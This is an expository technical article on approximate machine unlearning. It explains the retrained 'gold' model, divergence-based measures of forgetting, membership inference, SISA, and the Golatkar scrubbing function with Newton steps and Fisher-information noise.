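# Approximate unlearning toward a retrained model: the scrubbing function and the methods that followed

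## What unlearning asks for and what the gold model is

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine-learning model. Most of the research concerns neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by working through the examples repeatedly. Each example slightly affects many weights, so nobody can delete it from a trained network the way one deletes a row from a table. Cao and Yang introduced the idea of unlearning in 2015. According to *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026), they also set the goal that later work adopted, which is for the updated model to match one trained from scratch without the deleted data.

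### Why remove data, and why not just retrain

Deletion requests are the usual motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data, for instance when they withdraw consent or when the organisation processed the data unlawfully. Deleting the stored data may not be enough if a model has memorised it. A report from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) distinguishes deleting the training data from removing its influence on the model. In Opinion 28/2024, the board wrote that regulators may order a company to erase unlawfully processed data and, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself (EDPB, 2024). The French regulator, CNIL, accepts in *AI and GDPR* that cost or technical impossibility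 can sometimes justify refusing a request.

Other people want data removed because it is mislabeled or poisoned, meaning that an attacker planted it to make the model misbehave. These cases require less than a deletion request does. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, left poisoning out of their study because an owner repairing a poisoned model only needs to restore its accuracy, while a person who withdraws data is owed a model that their data did not shape at all.

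Retraining from scratch without the data is the obvious solution and satisfies everyone, but it takes a lot of computation and must be repeated for every new request. *Leveraging Distribution Matching to Make Approximate Machine Unlearning Faster* (2025) reports that removing one class of images from a classifier took about 3,177 seconds by retraining and 680 to 1,588 seconds by four faster methods. That is a modest saving on a small network, and the fastest method left the model with an accuracy of only 11.7% on the data it was supposed to keep. Retraining a large model takes far more computation in absolute terms. Sometimes retraining is impossible. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, give the example of federated learning, where the training data stays on users' own devices and the model's owner may have no access to it.

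### The gold model

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. If someone wants 100 of those training images removed, those 100 are the *forget set*, $D_f$, and the remaining 49,900 are the *retain set*, $D_r$. The *original model* is the network trained on both sets. The *gold model*, also called the retrained, reference or oracle model, is a network trained from scratch on the retain set alone, with the same architecture and training procedure. An unlearning method starts from the original model and returns an *unlearned model*, which should be as close to the gold model as possible.

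The term "the gold model" is slightly misleading, because training is random. The weights start from random values, and the algorithm draws the examples in small batches whose order changes on every pass. Bourtoule and colleagues add that parallel computation can make the order of updates unpredictable. Training twice on the same 49,900 images therefore produces two different sets of weights. The retain set determines a probability distribution over networks, $P(w \mid D_r)$, where $w$ stands for the weights and the randomness comes from the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the batch order.

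Comparing one unlearned network with one retrained network weight by weight proves little, because training on identical data can produce different weights, and training on different data can produce the same ones. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a proper test has to estimate how close the distribution that results from unlearning is to the one that results from retraining.

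### Measuring the gap

An invented example illustrates the three measures that this literature relies on. In this example, the forget set includes a photograph of a cat, and 99% of networks trained with the photograph classify it correctly. So do 80% of networks trained without it, because they have learned about cats from other photographs.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another distribution $Q$:

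$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With the original model as $P$ and the gold model as $Q$, this gives $0.99\ln(0.99/0.80) + 0.01\ln(0.01/0.20) \approx 0.18$ nats. The nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If an unlearning method brought the 99% down to 82%, the divergence would shrink to about 0.001. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the first calculation gives 0.43, so the order matters. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) puts the unlearned model first and the gold model second. It compares distributions over entire sets of weights, which is much harder to calculate than the divergence for one photograph.

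Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. It is an average of KL divergences:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y))\big]$$

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the photograph goes into the training set. Let $X$ be the outcome, and let $Y$ be whether the finished network classifies the photograph correctly. Averaged over the coin, the network is correct 89.5% of the time. The distribution of $Y$ diverges from that average by 0.076 nats when the photograph is in the training set and by 0.039 nats when it is out. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the mean of these, about 0.058 nats, whereas knowing the coin's outcome for certain would provide 0.69 nats. One correct answer therefore reveals only a little about whether the photograph was in the training set.

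Membership inference attacks exploit this leak. An attacker looks at how a model behaves on an example and guesses whether the example was in the training data. In the cat case, the best rule is to guess "in" when the network is correct and "out" when it is wrong. This guess succeeds $0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 59.5\%$ of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Real attacks use richer signals, such as the model's confidence, and do better. If an unlearned model has exactly the gold distribution, no rule can tell it apart from the gold model more often than chance, whatever signal the attacker uses.

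### Why zero accuracy is usually the wrong goal

If the images to be forgotten make up an entire class, a model has forgotten them when it can no longer classify them. A network trained without any images of a class never learns to give that label, and the gold models of Golatkar and colleagues misclassified 100% of the images in a removed class.

If only some of the cat images are removed, the gold model still trains on thousands of others. The removed images are new to it, so it should do about as well on them as on any unfamiliar image. Sun, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligned Data Removal via Twin Machine Unlearning*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. They removed 100 images from one class and retrained, and did this for each of the ten classes. On average, the gold models classified 86.9% of the removed images correctly, compared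 with 85.3% of the ordinary test set. Accuracy on the removed images ranged from 74% to 97% across classes, so no single target number would suit every request. In the experiments of Golatkar and colleagues, which used a different network and removed 100 images from one class, the gold model's accuracy was 80.7%.

Given these figures, driving accuracy on the forget set to zero looks like a mistake. Sun and colleagues tested random labelling, which continues training with random labels on the forget set. The resulting model classified 0% of the removed images correctly, 86.9 points below the gold model. Ordinary further training on the retain set came closer by this measure, at 13.1 points above gold, even though the model still classified 100% of the removed images correctly.

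Overshooting can make an unlearned model easier to tell from a gold one. Suppose an unlearned model always misclassifies the cat photograph. Its KL divergence from gold is now $\ln(1/0.20) \approx 1.61$ nats, roughly nine times what it was before any unlearning. An observer shown either an unlearned or a gold network, with equal probability, can guess "unlearned" whenever the network misclassifies the cat and be right 90% of the time. The best guess between the original model and gold was right only 59.5% of the time. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. They saw it in networks given random labels, whose confidence on the forget set fell to the level of blind guessing, which does not happen in a gold model.

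Unlearning should remove the *extra* performance that came from training on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a way to measure this for one example using Feldman's memorisation score, which is the probability that a model trained with the example predicts its label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. For the cat photograph the score is $0.99 - 0.80 = 0.19$. If the cat had been labelled "chair", a network trained on the photograph could memorise that label, but a network trained without it would have no reason to call a cat a chair, so the score would be close to 1. In this case the gold model fails to reproduce the training label and an unlearned model should fail too, so the correct accuracy on a forget set depends on which examples it contains.

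The same reasoning applies to language models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model that refuses every question about the forget set can score perfectly on tests that count wrong or missing answers, while a retrained model would often give a partly correct reply. They also describe how a model can forget too little. Suppose a developer trains a model on somebody's mathematical reasoning without permission and must later unlearn it. Blocking the original questions is not enough if the model keeps a general mathematical skill it gained from that data. It may keep the skill only if the gold model would also have it.

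Here "unlearning" has its older, narrower sense, which involves a specified forget set and a gold model to compare against. Researchers also use the word for making a model refuse harmful requests or lose a dangerous skill. Yoon and colleagues would rename those tasks. Triantafillou and colleagues would keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept and call the narrower task "untraining".

### Exact and approximate unlearning

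Exact unlearning produces the gold distribution itself. Full retraining does this trivially, but Bourtoule and colleagues found a method that needs less computation, which they named SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). They split the training data into separate parts, called shards, train one network on each, and combine the networks' predictions, for example by majority vote. Each example influences only the network trained on its shard, so deleting it requires retraining only that network. They also train on each shard slice by slice and save the weights before adding each new slice, so retraining can resume from the last save before the deleted example appeared.

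With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled deletions 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on one of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, SISA was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each network had too little data to learn a hard task well. Starting from networks already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points. The owner has to adopt SISA before training begins, so it cannot be applied to an ordinary network that has already been trained. The gold model it reproduces is another SISA ensemble, which may be less accurate than a single network trained on everything.

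Approximate unlearning accepts some distance from the gold model in exchange for speed. Yoon and colleagues define it generally, using a measure of distance between distributions and a tolerance $\tau$, and require the unlearned distribution to lie within $\tau$ of the gold one. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be equal. KL divergence is one measure. A popular alternative, borrowed from privacy research, sets two numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and requires that any event with probability $p$ under one distribution have probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta$ under the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, something that happens in half of all gold models could happen in at most 56.3% of unlearned ones.

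Xu and colleagues call it strong unlearning when the weights must be nearly indistinguishable from those of a retrained model, and weak unlearning when only the final outputs must be. Strong unlearning protects against observers who can read the weights (white-box access), while weak unlearning protects against those who can only submit inputs and see the outputs (black-box access). Weak unlearning is easier to achieve, but it may leave traces of the forget set in the weights.

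Many approximate methods have no proven tolerance. Researchers instead run the method, measure a few quantities such as accuracy on the forget set, and compare the results with those of a retrained network.

### Two roles of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network that has already been trained. Unlearning papers use it in two different ways, and descriptions of the early work do not always distinguish between them. For example, *MeGU* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says that the 2019 paper introduced a scrubbing function "during finetuning stage".

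In that paper, Golatkar and colleagues first trained a network on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which contained the forget set. They then applied the scrubbing function, a formula that maps the original model's weights to new ones in a single step. They pretrained the network because two short training runs that start from the same pretrained weights tend to end close together, so the original model and the gold model differ less and there is less to correct. However, the method cannot guarantee the removal of anything the network learned in pretraining.

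Many later methods unlearn by fine-tuning the original model with an objective meant to pull it toward the gold model. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone does not work well. Golatkar and colleagues tried it as a baseline for ten passes through the data, and the network still classified all 100 removed CIFAR-10 images correctly, as the networks of Sun and colleagues did. The original model already fits the retain set almost perfectly, so further training on it changes the weights little. A fine-tuning method needs some other signal of what the gold model would do, obtained without training the gold model.

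## The scrubbing function and its exact solution for quadratic losses

For some simple models, a formula converts the original model's weights into exactly the gold model's weights without further training. The formula is exact only when the loss, the number that training minimizes, is a quadratic function of the weights, which is not the case in a deep network. Golatkar and colleagues derived the formula in 2019 as part of a wider theory of forgetting that applies to any model produced by a random training procedure.

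### Readouts, scrubbing and the certificate

A *readout function*, $f(w)$, is Golatkar and colleagues' term for any computation an observer runs on the model to learn about the forget set. The model's error and confidence on the forget set are both readout functions. Relearn time is another, because anyone with the weights can resume training with the forget set and count the steps until the loss on it falls below some threshold.

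A *scrubbing function*, $S(w)$, maps the original model's weights to new weights. It may use the forget set, and it may add random noise. By their definition, $S$ is optimal for a readout $f$ if there is another function $S_0$ that does not depend on the forget set and for which

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid D)\,\|\,P(f(S_0(w)) \mid D_r)\big) = 0$$

The left-hand distribution comes from training on all the data, $D$, then scrubbing and computing the readout. The right-hand distribution comes from training on the retain set alone, then applying $S_0$ and computing the same readout. If the divergence is zero, the readout cannot help anyone guess which of the two procedures was used.

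Golatkar and colleagues describe $S_0$ as a certificate of forgetting, since it shows that somebody who never had the forget set could have produced the same result. The simplest $S_0$ leaves the weights unchanged, so the scrubbed model is compared with the gold model itself. If scrubbing adds noise, $S_0$ adds noise to the gold model too, because otherwise the noise alone would distinguish the two models. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*. They also run their unlearning procedure on the retrained model, with an empty forget set, and ask how well an attacker could tell the two results apart. The divergence can therefore be zero even when the scrubbed model is less accurate than the gold model without noise, since the noise may have ruined both models being compared.

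The certificate $S_0$ must not depend on the forget set, because otherwise the divergence could be zero without any forgetting. For example, suppose $S$ leaves the weights unchanged, while $S_0$ discards the weights it receives and trains a new network on all of $D$, including the forget set. The two outputs then have the same distribution, although $S$ has removed no information from the model.

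The definition is less strict than differential privacy, which requires that replacing any single training example barely change the distribution of trained weights. Differential privacy therefore constrains training itself and protects everyone in the dataset. Golatkar and colleagues' definition protects only the forget set, and only after scrubbing, so the owner can train the network in the ordinary way.

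### Why comparing weights covers every readout

Let $Y$ be some fact about the forget set that an attacker wants to know, such as whether it includes a certain photograph. If the retain set is fixed and the forget set is random, the readout can reveal only a limited amount about $Y$:

$$I(Y; f(S(w))) \le \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid D)\,\|\,P(f(S_0(w)) \mid D_r)\big)\Big]$$

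The proof starts from the fact that the readout contains no more information about $Y$ than about the forget set as a whole. Its information about the forget set equals the average divergence between its distribution for each possible forget set and its overall distribution. Replacing the overall distribution with any other fixed distribution, such as the certificate's, can only increase that average. This step requires the certificate's distribution to be the same for every forget set, which is another reason $S_0$ should not depend on the forget set.

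In the earlier cat example, a fair coin decided whether a photograph went into the training set, and a correct answer from the network revealed 0.058 nats about the coin. The inequality gives an upper bound of 0.09 nats, because the divergence from the gold model is 0.18 when the photograph is in and zero when it is out. The bound somewhat overestimates the information revealed, which is safer than underestimating it.

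It also counts only the information the model adds to what someone could guess without it. If the whole dataset consists of faces, anyone can guess that the forgotten pictures show two eyes, and scrubbing could not and should not prevent that.

The owner does not know which readout an attacker will choose. Golatkar and colleagues get around this with a standard fact about KL divergence, which is that applying the same function to two random quantities can never increase the divergence between them. A readout lumps many different settings of the weights together, for instance all those with an error of 12%, and lumping can hide a difference but cannot create one. So for every $f$,

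$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid D)\,\|\,P(f(S_0(w)) \mid D_r)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w) \mid D)\,\|\,P(S_0(w) \mid D_r)\big)$$

If the divergence between the weights is small, no readout can reveal much about the forgotten data, including readouts not yet invented. This standard is very demanding. Golatkar and colleagues concede that it assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure completely and can simulate every possible training run. Many settings of the weights also produce identical outputs, and the standard penalizes differences among them even if the attacker can see only outputs. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) later derived a separate bound for that weaker attacker in *Forgetting Outside the Box*.

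### The Forgetting Lagrangian

Making the divergence zero is easy if the model does not have to work afterwards. Setting every weight to a fixed constant does it. So does adding more and more Gaussian noise, the familiar bell-curve kind, until it drowns out whatever the weights contained. Minimising the loss on the retain set alone is no better, since, like fine-tuning on that set, it leaves the original model almost unchanged. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of the two, which they call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

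$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{S(w)}\big[L_r(w)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w) \mid D)\,\|\,P(S_0(w) \mid D_r)\big)$$

Here $L_r$ is the loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ is the weight on remaining information, in units of that loss per nat. A higher $\lambda$ causes more forgetting and makes the model worse.

The second term is impractical to compute. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that training a neural network produces, and estimating it for millions of weights would take far too many training runs.

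### Comparing runs with the same random seed

To make the problem tractable, Golatkar and colleagues compare training runs in pairs. Let $w$ be the weights from training on all the data with random seed $\epsilon$, and let $w'$ be the weights from training on the retain set with the same seed. Their *local forgetting bound* replaces the divergence between the two overall distributions with an average over seeds:

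$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w) \mid D)\,\|\,P(S_0(w) \mid D_r)\big) \le \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w) \mid D,\epsilon)\,\|\,P(S_0(w) \mid D_r,\epsilon)\big)\Big]$$

The inequality holds because mixing the outcomes of many seeds together can blur differences but cannot add any. Once the seed is fixed, training is deterministic, and the only randomness left is the noise that scrubbing adds. Suppose that scrubbing shifts the weights to $h(w)$ and then adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that specifies how much noise each direction receives, and that the certificate adds noise of the same kind to $w'$. The bound becomes

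$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[(h(w)-w')^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(w)-w')\Big]$$

This is half the squared distance between the shifted weights and the retrained weights, measured in units of the noise. The owner can reduce it by choosing a shift $h$ that moves the weights closer to $w'$, by adding more noise in the direction of the remaining gap, or both. Without noise, any gap makes the bound infinite.

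The bound can be very loose. As an extreme example, suppose a model has one weight and training has two equally likely seeds. The first seed leads to $-1$ on the full data and $+1$ on the retain set, and the second does the reverse. The two distributions of the weight are identical, so there is nothing to forget, but with no shift and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the local bound is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2/0.1)^2 = 200$ nats.

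The bound is therefore useful only if removing a few examples changes the outcome of each seed a little. Golatkar and colleagues assume this, and call it the stability of training. They also assume that the forget set is small, since otherwise the owner might as well retrain. Computing the bound requires $w'$, the retrained weights, so an owner who wants to avoid retraining cannot use it to check the result. It is a tool for researchers who have the resources to train both models and compare them.

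### The exact shift

The ideal shift would satisfy $h(w) = w'$ for every seed. Consider a model with a single weight $w$, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising half the sum of squared differences, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w - x_i)^2$. The best weight is the mean, 4. Suppose someone then asks for the 10 to be forgotten.

The loss on the retain set is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(w-1)^2 + (w-2)^2 + (w-3)^2]$. Its gradient is $3w - 6$, which equals 6 at $w = 4$. Its curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, is 3 everywhere. The gradient therefore falls by 3 for each unit that $w$ decreases, and reaches 0 at the minimum, two units away. The new weight is $4 - 6/3 = 2$, the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is exactly what retraining would produce.

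This is a *Newton step*. With many weights, the gradient is a vector, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, and the step is

$$h(w) = w - B^{-1}\nabla L_r(w)$$

where $B$ is the Hessian of the retain loss. The technique is much older than machine unlearning. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace its use for predicting the effect of removing data to 1981. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) applies it to unlearning in least-squares regression, where the loss is quadratic, and shows that the gradient left over after the step is exactly zero.

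The Newton step finds the minimum of the retain loss, so it matches the gold model only if training reaches that minimum. Golatkar and colleagues also derived a shift for training that stops earlier. They assume gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent in which the weights change continuously instead of in steps.

Let $A$ be the Hessian of the loss on all the data, $L_D$, and let $w_D^*$ and $w_r^*$ be the minima of the full loss and the retain loss. Under gradient flow on a quadratic loss, the distance to the minimum shrinks exponentially, and faster in directions with more curvature. A run that starts at $w_0$ and trains on all the data for a time $t$ (with the learning rate absorbed into $t$) ends at

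$$w = w_D^* + e^{-At}(w_0 - w_D^*)$$

Running this backwards recovers the starting point:

$$w_0 = w_D^* + e^{At}(w - w_D^*)$$

The gold model with the same seed starts from the same $w_0$ but slides down the retain loss instead:

$$w' = w_r^* + e^{-Bt}(w_0 - w_r^*)$$

Neither minimum has to be known in advance, because on a quadratic loss the gradient and the Hessian reveal how far away it is. Let $d = w - w_D^* = A^{-1}\nabla L_D(w)$ and $d_r = w - w_r^* = B^{-1}\nabla L_r(w)$. Substituting the second equation into the third yields

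$$h_t(w) = w - d_r + e^{-Bt}e^{At}d + e^{-Bt}(d_r - d)$$

In effect, the formula rewinds training to the start and replays it without the forget set. At $t = 0$ the exponentials equal the identity and the other terms cancel, leaving $h_0(w) = w$. This is correct because an untrained model has not learned anything from the forget set. The main text of the 2019 paper mistakenly prints the last bracket as $(d - d_r)$, which would move an untrained model by $2(d - d_r)$, but the final line of the proof in the appendix has the right sign. As $t$ grows, the terms with exponentials vanish, since $e^{At}d$ is the fixed starting distance $w_0 - w_D^*$ and $e^{-Bt}$ shrinks it to zero. This leaves $w - d_r$, the Newton step.

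The mean example shows how much the timing can matter. If the weight starts at 0 and training stops at $t = 0.25$, the original model has reached 2.53 and the gold model 1.06. The time-dependent formula maps 2.53 to 1.06 exactly. The Newton step would give 2, which the gold model would reach only at the end of training, and the formula with the misprinted sign would give $-0.83$.

Golatkar and colleagues tested the time-dependent version, with added noise, on logistic regression, a classifier whose loss is not quadratic. They trained it by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, stopped after ten passes through the data, and repeated this with 100 random seeds to see the distribution of weights. The task was to forget one of the two clusters that made up a class. After scrubbing, the distribution of weights overlapped almost perfectly with that of models retrained without the cluster, and less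 than one nat of information about the cluster remained. They report that accounting for the early stop was critical. However, the factor $e^{At}$, which rewinds training, magnifies any deviation from the assumed path, so they replaced $e^{-Bt}e^{At}$ with an approximation that cannot stretch any direction by more than a factor of about 2.7.

### Forgetting without the retain set

Computing $\nabla L_r$ and $B$ requires the retain set, which the owner may no longer have. If the original model sits at the minimum of the full loss, its total gradient is zero, so the retain gradient is simply the forget gradient with the opposite sign. The retain Hessian is the full Hessian minus the forget set's Hessian, $H_f$. An owner who saved the full Hessian $A$ at the end of training can therefore compute the same Newton step from the forget set alone:

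$$h(w) = w + (A - H_f)^{-1}\,\nabla L_f(w)$$

In the mean example, the forget gradient at 4 is $4 - 10 = -6$, the stored curvature is 4 and the curvature of the forgotten term is 1. The step again gives $4 - 6/(4 - 1) = 2$.

This variant depends heavily on training having converged. When applied to the run that stopped at 2.53, it gives 0.04, far from both the early-stopped gold model (1.06) and the converged one (2). The Hessian is also hard to store, since it has $10^{12}$ entries for a network with a million weights.

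Influence functions, a popular way to estimate the effect of removing data that takes less computation, divide by the full curvature without subtracting $H_f$. In the example, they would move the weight to $4 - 6/4 = 2.5$, only three quarters of the way to its retrained value. Rubinstein and Hopkins write that, in practice, influence functions often underestimate how much a removal changes a model. Influence functions remain common because the same inverted Hessian can be used for every deletion, whereas the Newton step needs a new one each time.

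### What noise buys when the step misses

Suppose the step in the mean example lands on 2.1 instead of 2, perhaps because of an error in the curvature. Without noise, anyone who knows the retain set can see that 2.1 is not its mean. With Gaussian noise, the bound is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1/0.1)^2 = 0.5$ nats for a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1/0.5)^2 = 0.02$ nats for a standard deviation of 0.5. If an attacker is equally likely to see a scrubbed weight or a retrained weight with the same noise, they can guess which it is 69% of the time with the smaller noise and 54% of the time with the larger.

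The extra protection reduces accuracy. The lowest possible retain loss here is 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.015 on average, and a standard deviation of 0.5 raises it by 0.375. Minimizing the Forgetting Lagrangian balances protection against accuracy. With $\lambda = 1$, the best standard deviation is about 0.24, at which the bound is 0.09 nats and the noise adds 0.09 to the loss. If the shift missed by less, the same protection would need less noise, and the loss would rise less.

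### Which assumptions fail in deep networks

If a loss is convex (roughly, it has a single valley) but not quadratic, its curvature changes along the Newton step, so the step doesn't land exactly on the retrained model. Researchers can often prove that the remaining error is small. For logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs, Rubinstein and Hopkins show that removing $k$ random examples out of $n$ from a model with $d$ weights leaves an error of about $kd/n^2$, up to logarithmic factors, provided that $k$ and $d$ are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. Doubling the dataset then cuts the error to about a quarter.

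Convex models with about as many weights as examples are harder. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that, as the number of weights $p$ grows in proportion to the data, the error shrinks like $p^{-0.5}$ after one Newton step and like $p^{-1.5}$ after two. Pandey and colleagues prove that one step plus well-chosen noise is still enough to hide the removal with almost no loss of accuracy. They say earlier work required two steps because its privacy definition called for more noise than necessary.

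Errors can also build up when deletion requests keep arriving. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) find in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* that one Newton step per deletion is enough if the owner privately keeps the weights without noise and the guarantee covers each published model separately. Three steps are needed if the owner keeps only the noisy published weights and the guarantee has to cover the whole sequence of models. None of these results extends to deep networks, where the loss is not convex.

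The Newton step also needs an invertible Hessian. Suppose the mean example had two weights and predicted their sum. Every pair that adds up to 2 would fit the retain set equally well, so the loss would be flat along that line and $B$ would have no inverse. Gradient flow from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$, while from $(1,0)$ it ends at $(1.5, 0.5)$, so the gold weights depend on the starting point, and $B$ contains no information about that point. Golatkar and colleagues raised this objection to their own earlier method in their 2020 paper, since deep networks commonly have more weights than training examples. More data would not entirely remove the problem. In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the output unchanged. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep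 Learning* (2026) proves that, for one family of such networks, symmetry alone forces a number of flat directions that grows with the square of the layer width, regardless of the data.

In other directions the loss may curve downwards, which gives the Hessian negative eigenvalues. Owners often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that negative eigenvalues are then common. If the slope were 6 and the curvature $-3$, the Newton formula would move the weight two units uphill. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found extremely large negative eigenvalues in an open-weight OpenAI language model with 120 billion parameters, but this is only suggestive because the text used for the measurement may not have been in the model's training data. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with a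 related matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. Golatkar and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions.

Gradient flow also describes the training of deep networks poorly. Training takes steps of a finite size set by the learning rate $\eta$, and on a quadratic loss the steps overshoot further and further if the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. In the mean example the full loss has curvature 4, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the weight would jump back and forth across its minimum at 4 forever. According to *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026), deep networks spend a large part of training with their highest curvature near this threshold. The weights oscillate along a path that gradient flow does not track, which undermines any formula for rewinding that path.

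The assumption that training is stable holds poorly at the start of training and better later. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same seed, after slightly altering one network in each pair. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the two networks into different valleys of the loss. The same change had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Removing an example alters the updates from the first pass through the data, so two networks trained from scratch can easily diverge even if they share a seed. Pretrained networks were far more stable, although longer pretraining made some language models less stable.

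This supports the decision of Golatkar and colleagues to start from pretrained networks. They also measured the retain loss along the straight line between an original and a retrained network, and found it convex and almost flat. The measurement covers only one of many directions, and a Newton step divides by the curvature, so it magnifies any error in the gradient where the loss is nearly flat. But the flatness also means that noise along this line can hide the difference between the two networks with little loss of accuracy, and for deep networks Golatkar and colleagues relied on noise instead of the shift.

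## Scrubbing deep networks by adding noise

Golatkar and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. They found that their version of the matrix was too crude for working out where to move the weights, but good enough for estimating how much noise each weight could tolerate.

### The Fisher information matrix

A classifier with weights $w$ gives each label $y$ a probability $p_w(y \mid x)$ for an input $x$. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly these probabilities react to small changes in the weights:

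$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r,\; y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\big[\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)^T\big]$$

The Fisher information is computed using inputs from the retain set and labels from the network's own predictions. Suppose a model has one weight and classifies a picture as a cat with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. A small change in the weight therefore affects the predicted probability much more when $p = 0.5$.

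$F$ is an average of outer products of vectors with themselves, so it has no negative eigenvalues. It equals the Hessian for logistic regression and approximates it for deep networks. The full matrix is as large as the Hessian, so Golatkar and colleagues computed only its diagonal, which has one number per weight.

### How much noise to add in each direction

Suppose the shifted weights $h(w)$ miss the retrained weights $w'$ by a random error with covariance $\Sigma_h$. Adding noise with covariance $\Sigma$ raises the retain loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma)$ on average, where $B$ is the Hessian of the retain loss and the trace, tr, sums the diagonal entries. The local forgetting bound becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_h)$, which shrinks as the noise grows. The Forgetting Lagrangian is then

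$$\mathcal{L} = L_r(h(w)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_h)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\Sigma$ to zero gives $\Sigma B \Sigma = \lambda \Sigma_h$. If the error is equally large in every direction, with variance $\sigma_h^2$, the best noise is

$$\Sigma = \sqrt{\lambda \sigma_h^2}\;B^{-1/2}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this formula reproduces the standard deviation of 0.24 from the earlier example of fitting a mean.

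The noise is largest in the directions where the retain loss is flattest. If one direction has curvature 100 and another 0.01, the flatter one receives noise with 100 times the variance, but that noise adds only a hundredth as much to the loss. Golatkar and colleagues illustrate this with two networks trained on handwritten digits from the same seed, one with the fives and one without. Some filters (small pattern detectors inside the network) specialized in fives and differed between the networks, while others were identical. The retain loss hardly depends on the specialized filters once the fives are gone, so scrubbing can destroy them.

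A more recent experiment gives some support to this. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorize. Keeping only the 45 or so directions with the highest Fisher information in the first layer preserved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but cut accuracy on the memorized images to about 30%. However, photographs share features, so they are probably harder to separate this way than random noise.

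Adding equal noise to every weight can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 81.2% to 31.7%. EfficientNet-B0, another classifier, lost less than ten points with ten times as much noise, so no single noise level suits every network.

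### Dropping the Newton step

Golatkar and colleagues intended to combine this noise with the Newton step, but the diagonal of the Fisher matrix approximated $B$ too poorly for a full step. A diagonal approximation omits how weights compensate for one another. Suppose two weights each have curvature 1 and the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are 0.9. If the gradient is $(1,-1)$, the exact Newton step has components of size 10, while the diagonal version has components of size 1. If the gradient is $(1,1)$, the diagonal step is almost twice as long as the exact one.

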